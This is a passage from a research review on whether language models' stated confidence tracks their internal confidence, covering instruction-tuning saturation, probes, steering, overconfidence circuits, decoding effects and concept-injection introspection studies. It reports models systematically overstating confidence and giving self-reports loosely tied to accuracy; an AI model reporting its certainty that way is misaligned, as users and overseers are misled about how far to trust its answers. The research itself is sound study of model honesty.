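In many instruction-tuned models, internal confidence clusters at high values. In Zhang and colleagues' data, these models gave their chosen option an average probability of about 0.88, compared with about 0.6 for base models, but were no more accurate.

This matters because an ordinary correlation depends heavily on a few distant points. Suppose a model's internal confidence is 0.999 on 50 questions, 0.99 on 45 and 0.5 on the last 5, and it reports 10 for the first group and 9 for the rest. The model is a perfect quantizer, but the correlation is 0.27 because nearly all the variation in internal confidence comes from the 5 low questions, which share a label with the 45. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is 0.98. The average of 0.135 is an ordinary correlation, so it does not by itself show that the reports are out of order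 in models with saturated probabilities.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured how much saturation appears after pretraining by comparing five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens as internal confidence. This was 0.95 or higher for 6% to 13% of the base models' answers and 24% to 40% of the instruction-tuned models' answers. After instruction tuning, wrong answers at that level were 10 to 35 times as common, and accuracy was 8 to 11 percentage points lower. Removing the chat format from the prompt reduced these confident errors, but they were still at least four times as common as in the base models, so the format alone cannot explain most of the saturation.

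Training can raise a model's internal confidence without making that confidence a worse guide to which answers are right. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that instruction tuning made two families of coding models more certain about programs that failed their tests. In one family, DeepSeekCoder, certainty tended to be slightly higher for incorrect programs before tuning, but slightly higher for correct ones afterward, with an AUROC of about 0.57.

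One proposed cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model scores the answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that these scoring models often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct. This training cannot be the only cause, because Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that a Mistral model also concentrated its answers more after instruction tuning, and its developer describes no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

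Jang and colleagues also show that a saturated output probability does not prove that the model has lost the graded information. They asked GPT-4o how the American public would answer 100 survey questions. When the model answered once for each of 100 fictional respondents, its answers varied far too little, and their distributions differed from the real ones by 0.46 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When it described the whole distribution in one reply, the difference was 0.22. The model's descriptions were more finely graded here than its individual answers. Public opinion is not the model's own confidence, but the result is a reason not to assume that an output probability of 0.99 is the true state and a more moderate report is the error.

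### A case where the report is the flat side

One small model shows the opposite pattern. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, had Qwen2-VL-2B identify food in 100 photographs by choosing from four options, then repeated the test with 18 degraded versions of the images. Ferdous measured internal confidence as the mean probability of the answer's tokens. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions.

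The headline comparison on clean images is fragile, because the model made only one error there. The conditions with more errors are better evidence:

| Condition | Errors in 100 | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
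| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In the first four conditions, the token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than the reports did, as one would expect if the model gave almost the same label to internal states that differed in a useful way. Ferdous cautions that the worked examples in the prompt may have encouraged the model to repeat the same label. In severe low light, the token probabilities failed too. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but average token probability fell by only about 6 points, so reporting it more faithfully would have helped little.

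### Changing the prompt changes the report

If stated confidence depended only on internal confidence, irrelevant text before a question should not affect how well the two agree. Zhang and colleagues added short remarks to the prompts of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The remarks criticised the model's earlier answers, praised them, or were nonsense, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In another version, they instructed the model to make its confidence rating reflect its final-layer probabilities.

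| Added text | Mean rating (0–10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised the ratings and weakened their association with internal confidence. The instruction to match probabilities did not significantly change the ratings or the association. Irrelevant remarks raised the ratings slightly more than criticism did, so the model's response to the user's attitude can explain only part of the increase.

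A constant upward bias would not weaken the correlations. The added text must also have either added variation unrelated to internal confidence or pushed different ratings together near the top of the scale, but the averages do not show which.

The example ratings in a prompt gave clearer evidence of merging. Base models saw two worked examples, each with a confidence rating, before each question. When the two ratings were identical, the models' own ratings varied less and followed internal confidence less well. Ratings that were close but different, such as 5 and 6, worked better. Very high example ratings pushed most reports into the 8 to 10 range. The number of labels a model uses therefore depends partly on the prompt, and changing the prompt can sometimes recover the lost gradation. But the examples also affected accuracy, so they may have changed the models' internal confidence too.

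Asking for a rating had little effect on answer probability, the internal measure. When Zhang and colleagues removed the request, answer probabilities did not change significantly in instruction-tuned models. In base models, the average rose from 0.57 or 0.60, depending on the prompt, to 0.62.

### Overstatement on hard questions

A large gap between stated and internal confidence is evidence of bias, but stated confidence may still be as finely graded as internal confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured this gap in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One of their tests was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered 500 questions under several prompt wordings, then gave its confidence as a decimal in a follow-up reply. They measured internal confidence as the probability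 of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all valid letters.

The published accuracies and gaps imply roughly these averages:

| Model | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Stated minus internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 69% | 94% | 25 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 60% | 93% | 34 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 44% | 90% | 47 points |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 49% | 98% | 49 points |
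| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 22% | 83% | 60 points |

Llama's average internal confidence nearly matched its accuracy, so almost all of the overstatement arose in the report. Gemma's internal confidence was 53 points above its accuracy, and its stated confidence was 25 points higher still. Even if Gemma had reported its internal confidence perfectly, it would have misled users, because that confidence was itself too high.

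On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than internal confidence and sometimes worse. The results fit reports stuck near 90% better than a constant bias, because a constant bias would still appear on easy questions, where a report near 90% would look accurate despite being far too high on hard ones. They don't establish that models reduce confidence to a few levels, because two averages can differ by 50 points whether or not individual ratings follow individual probabilities.

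The overstatement persisted when Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. The gap changed little for four models. It fell from 60 points to 37 for Llama, but only one prompt wording produced enough readable percentages from Llama to count.

### Asking the same model in three ways

If different ways of asking a model for its confidence all draw on one internal quantity, its answers should rank questions in a similar order. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model faced 3,000 questions, half factual and half mathematical. It reported its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and by choosing to answer or pass. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer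 −2, and a pass 0.

Before seeing the results, Ghosh and colleagues set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating these formats as equivalent. None came close:

- number and label: 0.13
- label and decision to answer: 0.25
- number and decision to answer: −0.07

Of the 15,000 numeric confidence reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Under the scoring rule, answering has a better expected score than passing only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had reported a confidence of at least 90.

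Saturation explains why the correlations with the number are small, but not why one is negative. If two formats each reduce the same internal confidence to a few labels, they can merge different cases, but they can't rank cases in opposite orders. So unless the negative correlation comes from differences between models or subjects, the answers in at least one format depended on something other than that confidence. This is evidence of substitution or noise in addition to coarse labels.

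Ghosh and colleagues then compared the verbal reports with a linear probe. They had each model answer every question ten times and trained the probe to predict, from the activation at the end of the prompt, whether the answers would vary in meaning more than usual. The rank correlation between the raw verbal reports and the probe was 0.086. Since rank correlations ignore the distances between values, bunching near 1 is a less plausible explanation for this figure than for the earlier 0.135. But the probe estimated, before the model had answered, how consistent its answers would be, which is not quite the same as confidence in a particular answer.

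The probe may also have relied partly on the wording of the questions. At the first layer where it became informative, it did no better in 9 of 11 factual test groups than a classifier that used only the words of the question. At its best layer, it beat that classifier in all 11 groups by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC, although choosing the best of 21 layers favours the probe.

One 7-billion-parameter base model used essentially two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea". This is the clearest case of coarse reporting in the study, but Ghosh and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude any signal with fewer than three values, so it is unknown whether the model's internal confidence was generally higher when it answered "certain" than when it answered "no idea".

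### Good calibration with little information

The study also shows how calibration can hide weak reports. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It has three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability here means calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

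Ghosh and colleagues compared three recalibrated measures on the same 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly:

| Measure | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Linear probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The verbal labels were the best calibrated, but their resolution was only half that of agreement among repeated answers. Uncertainty was about 0.20, so the labels accounted for about 16% of it, the probe for 25% and agreement among repeated answers for 31%. Coarse reporting would lower resolution, but so would random variation in the labels.

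### Which internal measure?

Token probability reflects doubt about wording as well as doubt about facts. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model can split its probability among equivalent phrasings. For example, a model that is sure of an answer may divide its probability between "New York" and "New York City". The problem is severe in translation, where many wordings are correct. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) asked two models to rate individual words or tokens in their translations. The ratings had little or no correlation with token probabilities. Both measures detected errors about equally well, and neither did so reliably, so the weak correlation does not show that the ratings are the faulty measure. The ratings were also not quite self-reports, because the models gave them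 in a separate prompt that did not identify the translations as their own.

Even the probability of a fixed answer depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence the same and varied only the prompt used to measure token probabilities. Across five models and four sets of questions, average internal confidence was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so it did better than internal confidence only after the bare question. The original prompt is the more sensible choice for studying self-reports because it recreates the state in which the model gave the answer.

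Measured calibration also depends on how token confidence is calculated. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated it both as the raw probability of the chosen letter and as its share of the total probability of the valid letters. The choice of method changed expected calibration error by 0.149 on average, more than the difference between base and instruction-tuned models in Zhang and colleagues' study.

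Semantic entropy avoids the wording problem because it puts sampled answers that imply each other into one group. With p as each group's share of the probability,

semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

If three of five answers mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", and each answer counts equally, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If all five mean "Paris", it is zero. Five equally weighted answers can produce only seven different entropies, so steps in a plot of stated confidence against entropy may come from the entropy measure itself. Weighting answers by their probability, as Zhang and colleagues do, makes the entropy somewhat more graded. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes alternatives that measure how similar answers are instead of sorting them into separate groups.

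Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence in free-form answers with semantic entropy in ten pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. On trivia questions, the average correlation (with entropy's sign reversed so that higher means more confident) was about 0.19 for base models and 0.40 for instruction-tuned ones. On questions about a passage, no model's correlation exceeded 0.25. The prompts for both tasks included worked examples with random confidence ratings, which may have taught the models that ratings need not match answers. Even so, the trivia result shows that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence can follow an internal measure to a moderate degree.

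It is less clear how well semantic entropy predicts correctness in instruction-tuned models. Huang and colleagues found that its AUROC was 0.78 in base models but 0.51, close to guessing, after instruction tuning. When they resampled the instruction-tuned models' confident errors, 68% produced the same false answer again. Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, tested mostly instruction-tuned models and found that agreement among repeated answers was their most informative measure. Their questions included mathematics, where models may be less likely to repeat the same wrong answer, but neither study tests whether this explains the difference.

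Zhang and colleagues also compared two internal measures in Qwen2.5-14B. Stated confidence correlated positively with the probability of the chosen answer in 15 of 16 tests. It correlated negatively in 11 with the entropy of the probabilities over all options, again with the sign reversed so that higher values mean more certainty. This disagreement is less serious than it looks, because the two comparisons also used different confidence ratings. For the entropy test, the researchers asked for a confidence rating for every option and averaged them. A model certain of one option out of four could rate them 10, 0, 0 and 0, while an undecided model could rate each 2.5. Both sets of ratings average 2.5, so averaging can remove the difference that entropy measures.

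Stated confidence can follow internal confidence much more closely when a model reasons in writing before it reports. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found strong positive correlations between reasoning models' stated confidence and a measure based on the probabilities of words that tend to accompany right or wrong solutions. Those words also appear in the written reasoning, so a model could base its stated confidence on that text without separate access to its internal confidence.

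Stated confidence and token probability may each capture a different part of what a model represents. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted linear probes to activations just before the answer. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in recalibrated token confidence. Activations explained 27% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token confidence explained. Stated confidence that differs from the answer's probability may therefore still track a graded internal state.

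## Where between the hidden state and the printed number is the gradation lost?

A model may never compute a graded confidence, or it may compute one but base its report on something else. It may also carry the graded confidence to the last layer and lose the detail when it chooses a token.

### A confidence signal next to the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model works out its stated confidence only when asked, or assesses each answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it on request. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contained a trivia question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten confidence categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:".

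When a language model processes a token, it can use only that token and earlier ones. At the line break, Gemma has received the question and the answer but not the request for a rating, so any confidence signal there cannot be a response to the request.

The researchers first looked for such a signal by steering. They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 answers with the highest ratings, then over 25 with the lowest, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a confidence vector. Adding this vector at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, where Gemma produces its rating, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break.

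One patching experiment replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that Gemma could no longer assess what it had said. Its ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original layer 25 activation at the line break alone brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activation at the next token brought back none. The reverse test, called noising, left the answer intact and replaced the activation at the line break with an average over confident and unconfident answers. This partly disrupted the ratings.

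These results don't show whether the line break holds a confidence signal or only a copy of the answer, so Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break activations between questions. Giving a highly rated question the activation from a low-rated one lowered Gemma's rating, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had no such directional effect, so the activation carries some information about confidence that transfers from one question to another.

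The last test blocked attention between particular tokens to trace the route information takes, using a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's access to the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed the digit in only about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed the digit in about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that Gemma assesses the answer at the line break and retrieves the result later at the final colon.

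This is probably the main route but not the only one. With the original long prompt, blocking the link from the line break to the final colon had no effect, perhaps because the signal also travelled through the hundred or so tokens between them. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, adding noise at the line break had no effect, although patching and swapping still worked. Probes detected information about confidence building up over the written reasoning, so the model may have had a second copy of that information there.

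The claim that models assess their answers while writing them should also be treated with some caution, because in these experiments Gemma was given an answer it had written earlier. When it first wrote that answer, the confidence instructions came at the start of the prompt. Its ratings from the two occasions correlated at 0.63, so the position of the instructions, or the second reading, changed the ratings considerably.

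### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their mean, minimum and variance. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The stated confidence may therefore partly reflect an assessment of the answer that is separate from its token probabilities.

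None of this shows how finely graded that assessment is. The probe predicted the category Gemma reported, which it could do even if the stored signal had exactly ten levels. The steering results are averages over 200 questions, and an average can rise smoothly even if each rating jumps from one category to the next. To show that the report merges states, researchers would need to compare answers within a single category.

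There is indirect evidence that activations contain more information than the report does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that in Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, AUROC was 0.837 for a probe at a middle layer, 0.805 for one at the last layer and 0.554 for the printed confidence. However, the probes had the advantage of being trained on right-or-wrong labels.

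### Does the signal affect what models do?

If internal confidence influences a model's choices, researchers can test whether the printed report predicts those choices as well as an internal measure does. A companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran this test on four models with 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions. Each model first answered every question without the option to abstain. The researchers recorded a verbal confidence rating in ten categories and the probability of the chosen option, after rescaling the logits so that the probabilities better matched accuracy. They then asked the questions again with an option to abstain.

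Confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions and was equally likely to answer or abstain when its token confidence was about 77%. The chance of abstaining fell gradually, by about 12 points for each additional 10 points of confidence.

Steering Gemma 3 27B's activations toward low confidence raised its abstention rate from 28.2% to 66.5%, and steering them toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. This is weaker evidence about confidence than it appears. The researchers built the steering vector by contrasting questions on which the best answer was far more probable than the abstention option with questions on which the two were closer. Such a vector should change how often the model abstains, whether or not it represents confidence in general. The first-round measurements avoid this problem because the models had no abstention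 option in that round.

The table compares how well the two measures predicted abstention. The scores are pseudo-R², where 0 means no better than predicting the average rate and higher is better. All the predictions also used other information, such as question difficulty.

| Model | Other information only | With token confidence | With ten-category report | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
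| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

The verbal report was about as good a predictor as token confidence, despite having only ten categories. In all four models, combining the two measures gave better predictions than using either alone. This was also true when the researchers told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, though in DeepSeek the report then added very little.

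The reports were much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence. They seem to track something that affects the model's decisions but is only loosely related to accuracy.

Even after the researchers accounted for both confidence measures, Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. They describe both measures as lossy readouts of a richer internal state. The study doesn't identify the extra information in the activations, but it apparently isn't knowledge of which answers were right. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only 0.59, and the part of its score that the two confidence measures didn't already capture was useless for predicting abstention.

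The two studies also differ on where confidence first appears. In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiments, steering just before the answer had no effect on the ratings. The models in the multiple-choice study could read every option before answering, which may have let them assess their choice earlier.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

The quantity a model reports may have little to do with its chance of being right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined this in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on each question as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. One probe predicted this share from activations on a prompt that asked only for an answer. A second predicted stated confidence from activations on a prompt that asked only for a rating.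 In the Qwen base model, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation on test questions, and the second up to 85%.

Miao and Ungar compared the two probes' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

That number alone doesn't prove that accuracy and stated confidence are unrelated. On a chart of height and weight, the axes are at right angles, but taller people tend to be heavier. Besides, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

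Miao and Ungar's stronger evidence comes from removing directions from the activations. After they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. After they instead removed ten that predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The directions for one quantity explained at most about 6% of the variation in the other.

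In these models, then, much of the problem is substitution, which finer reports would not cure.

The angle between the directions depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted average activations for low values from those for high values, the cosine reached 0.26 on the prompt that asked only for a rating. On a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions were partly opposed. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. That explanation is doubtful because the prompt asked for the rating first and, according to their methods section, they always took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

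Miao and Ungar also tried to correct the reports. They built a steering vector by asking the same questions under eleven prompts, most of which told the model to be more or less confident. Steering with it changed the average stated confidence smoothly. On mathematics problems, Llama's average was 18% with strong negative steering, 45% with none and 86% with strong positive steering. They then used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and steered the model by the amount expected to bring its average report to that target. Expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

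They conclude that models have an estimate of how likely they are to be right but fail to report it. The experiment does show that the reporting stage can produce intermediate values, at least as an average of 50 reports per question. It is weaker evidence that the model has a usable estimate of its own accuracy, because that estimate came from an outside probe trained on the results of many attempts at other questions.

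### Circuits that raise stated confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the error to specific components that push stated confidence upward in two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. At the position where the rating begins, the researchers took the average logit for six high ratings, from 70 to 99, and subtracted the average for six low ones, from 0 to 30. The larger the result, the more the model favors a high rating.

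They selected wrong answers that the models had rated highly, keeping only those where substituting the correct answer sharply reduced the gap. Then they estimated how much each connection between components contributed to that change. The important components were mostly MLPs, plus a few attention heads, in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, which has 36 layers, nearly all were in layers 24 to 35. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap.

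A control experiment on Qwen suggests what these components respond to. Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with four alternatives:

| Replacement | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the correct answer | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.68 |

Any change of answer reduced the gap by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues infer that the circuit raises confidence in whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. But they had selected questions where the model gave high confidence to its own wrong answer and low confidence to the correct one, so they were unlikely to find a circuit sensitive to correctness. When they applied the same method to questions where inserting the correct answer raised confidence, they found a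 circuit that shared none of its ten most important components with the first.

A bias in the logits toward high ratings raises the average rating. If the bias is strong enough, the model will also give the same high rating for many different levels of internal confidence. Weakening the bias might then restore some gradation as well as lower the average.

Llama's results on one set of trivia questions suggest that this happens only up to a point. Steering the ten most important components away from overconfidence at a strength of 0.5 reduced expected calibration error from 0.570 to 0.063. Increasing the strength to 0.6 reduced the error further, to 0.020, but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same at both strengths, so the Brier score almost certainly worsened because the ratings lost resolution, meaning they became worse at separating right answers from wrong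 ones, even though they were closer to actual accuracy on average.

Platt scaling can also achieve much of the improvement in calibration without changing the model. It fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy and keeps the ratings in the same order. When Zhao and colleagues tried it, Llama's calibration error fell to 0.008 on half of the same questions. The circuits explain much of why stated confidence is too high, but less of why it has so few levels.

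### Choosing a token

The last step is greedy decoding, which the expected-value rating avoids. If p(v) is the probability of rating v,

expected-value rating = Σ v × p(v)

where the probabilities of the allowed ratings add up to 1. Suppose a model rates its confidence in two answers from 0 to 9:

| | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Expected value | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 7.25 | 7 |
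| Second answer | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 6.75 | 7 |

The model leans upward from 7 in the first case and downward in the second, but a reader sees 7 in both. Researchers use this average for ratings of mood as well as confidence.

Greedy decoding can also put reports in the wrong order. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.40 and gives 8 and 9 a probability of 0.30 each, the expected value is 7.9 and the printed rating is 7. If it instead gives 8 a probability of 0.40 and gives 6 and 7 a probability of 0.30 each, the expected value falls to 7.1 but the printed rating rises to 8. So greedy decoding isn't strictly a quantizer of the expected value. Models' preference for multiples of five could produce similar reversals, because it favours certain labels regardless of the other probabilities.

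The average of a two-digit rating is harder to calculate when a model writes one digit at a time. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) multiply the average tens digit by 10 and add the average units digit. This is approximate because the probabilities for the second digit depend on which first digit the model has printed. For example, if a model would print 95 with a probability of 0.55 and 80 with a probability of 0.45, the true average is 88.25. The average tens digit is 8.55, and once the model has printed a 9, the units digit is certain to be 5, so the formula gives 90.5. An exact calculation would require running the model again for every possible first digit.

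### More values, but how much more information?

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested this method on Qwen3-32B with four classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. The model's printed confidence took at most 12 different values on any task, while the averages from its digit probabilities took between 630 and 2,227.

The additional values can help users reject doubtful answers. On the film reviews, the model printed only eight confidence values, and more than half of its reports were 95%. Rejecting the 23.6% of answers with the lowest printed confidence left the remainder 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user had to move to the next threshold and reject 39.7% of answers, compared with 28.1% when using the digit probabilities.

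This example exaggerates the benefit. The published percentages imply about 869 reviews, so the lower threshold missed the 98% target by one wrong answer. They also imply that the next label covered about 140 reviews, 7 of them wrong. Rejecting reviews with that label at random would on average have reached 98% after about 24 rejections, bringing the total share rejected to 26.4%. Adding a random decimal to each printed number would therefore have solved the problem about as well as the digit probabilities did.

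Using more distinct values adds information only if the differences between them relate to something of interest. Merdjanovska and colleagues included a baseline of purely random confidence scores, which took many different values but had an AUROC of 0.482, about the same as guessing.

AUROC is a good test of whether the finer scores are informative, because it counts a tie between a right and a wrong answer as half a success. Suppose half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones have the label "95". A quarter of all right-wrong pairs are then tied. Ordering all of these pairs correctly would raise the AUROC by 0.125, while breaking the ties at random would leave it unchanged on average. Across the four tasks, replacing the printed numbers with averages computed from the digit probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670.

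For this model, choosing a token removed hundreds of distinct values but very little information about correctness. If its activations contain much more of that information, most of the loss must happen before the model computes the digit probabilities. Those probabilities might still reflect differences in internal confidence that are unrelated to whether an answer is right. Merdjanovska and colleagues didn't compare the probabilities with activations, so we can't tell from their results whether they do.

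## Can models tell how strong a change in their own activations is?

Studies of stated confidence compare a model's reports with a proxy for its internal state. In concept injection, researchers choose the strength of the change, so they can compare the model's report of that strength with a known number.

### Concept injection step by step

Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic ran the best-known version of the experiment, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey asked the model to tell him about dust and recorded the activation just before its reply. He then subtracted the average activation for the same request with other words. The difference, v, stands for the concept. In a new conversation, he added it to the activations h at the same layer:

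h ← h + αv

The number α is the injection strength. Later layers process the altered activation as if the model had computed it. Doubling α doubles the size of the change but not necessarily its effect, because later layers do not respond in proportion.

The same α can mean different things in different studies. Lindsey multiplied the vector v by α without rescaling it, while other researchers first scaled v to a length of 1. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* defines the dose as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of an activation at that layer, so a dose of 0.6 means a change 60% as long as a typical activation.

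Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply. He set four criteria for introspection:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
- Grounding: the description would change if the state changed.
- Internality: the state affects the description through the model's internal computation, so the model is not just reading its earlier output.
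- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before describing it.

Lindsey asked about detection as well as content because of the last criterion. A vector for "dust" makes a model more likely to write "dust", so the word alone is weak evidence that the model detected the injection. The model had to report an injected thought before it mentioned the concept. Lindsey treats such a report as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, which he did not test directly.

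### How detection changes with strength

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one.

At low strengths, the model usually denied that anything had happened. Correct detection was most common at strengths of 2 and 4. At high strengths, the model wrote about the concept instead of answering the question. With a strong "vegetables" vector, for example, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and at still higher strengths it produced garbled text. Correct detection therefore rises and then falls as α increases. Because the fall occurs when the model can no longer answer the question, it isn't evidence that the model perceived a weaker injection. Only a limited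 range of strengths can therefore be used to study self-reports.

The model detected some concepts at strengths where it missed others, and it was best at recognising abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it detected only 9 in 100. These differences make an average detection rate hard to interpret, because the average would rise smoothly with strength even if each concept had its own sharp threshold.

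### When "yes" is not detection

An injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

The evidence from large open models is more mixed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither reported one in the 80 control trials without an injection. Direct questions with an obvious "no" answer showed little general bias toward "yes". But when the researchers asked absurd questions in the same conversational setting as the experiment, Qwen often answered "yes". At one layer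 and strength that worked well for detection, in 29% of trials it said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported injected thoughts more often than it made either claim, so the bias explains only part of the effect at that layer. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

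Both models detected a change more often than they correctly identified it. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without reliable access to its content. If so, they might be better at judging a change's size than at identifying its content.

In a smaller model, the bias explains everything. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought and measured how far the injection raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No":

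shift = (logit of Yes − logit of No) with injection − (logit of Yes − logit of No) without injection

They measured the same shift for control questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and were almost equal in size, differing by an average of 0.006 logits. The logits respond to the injection by degrees, but the response does not depend on what the question asks. A researcher who plotted the probability of "Yes" against strength without the control questions could mistake this graded bias for graded introspection.

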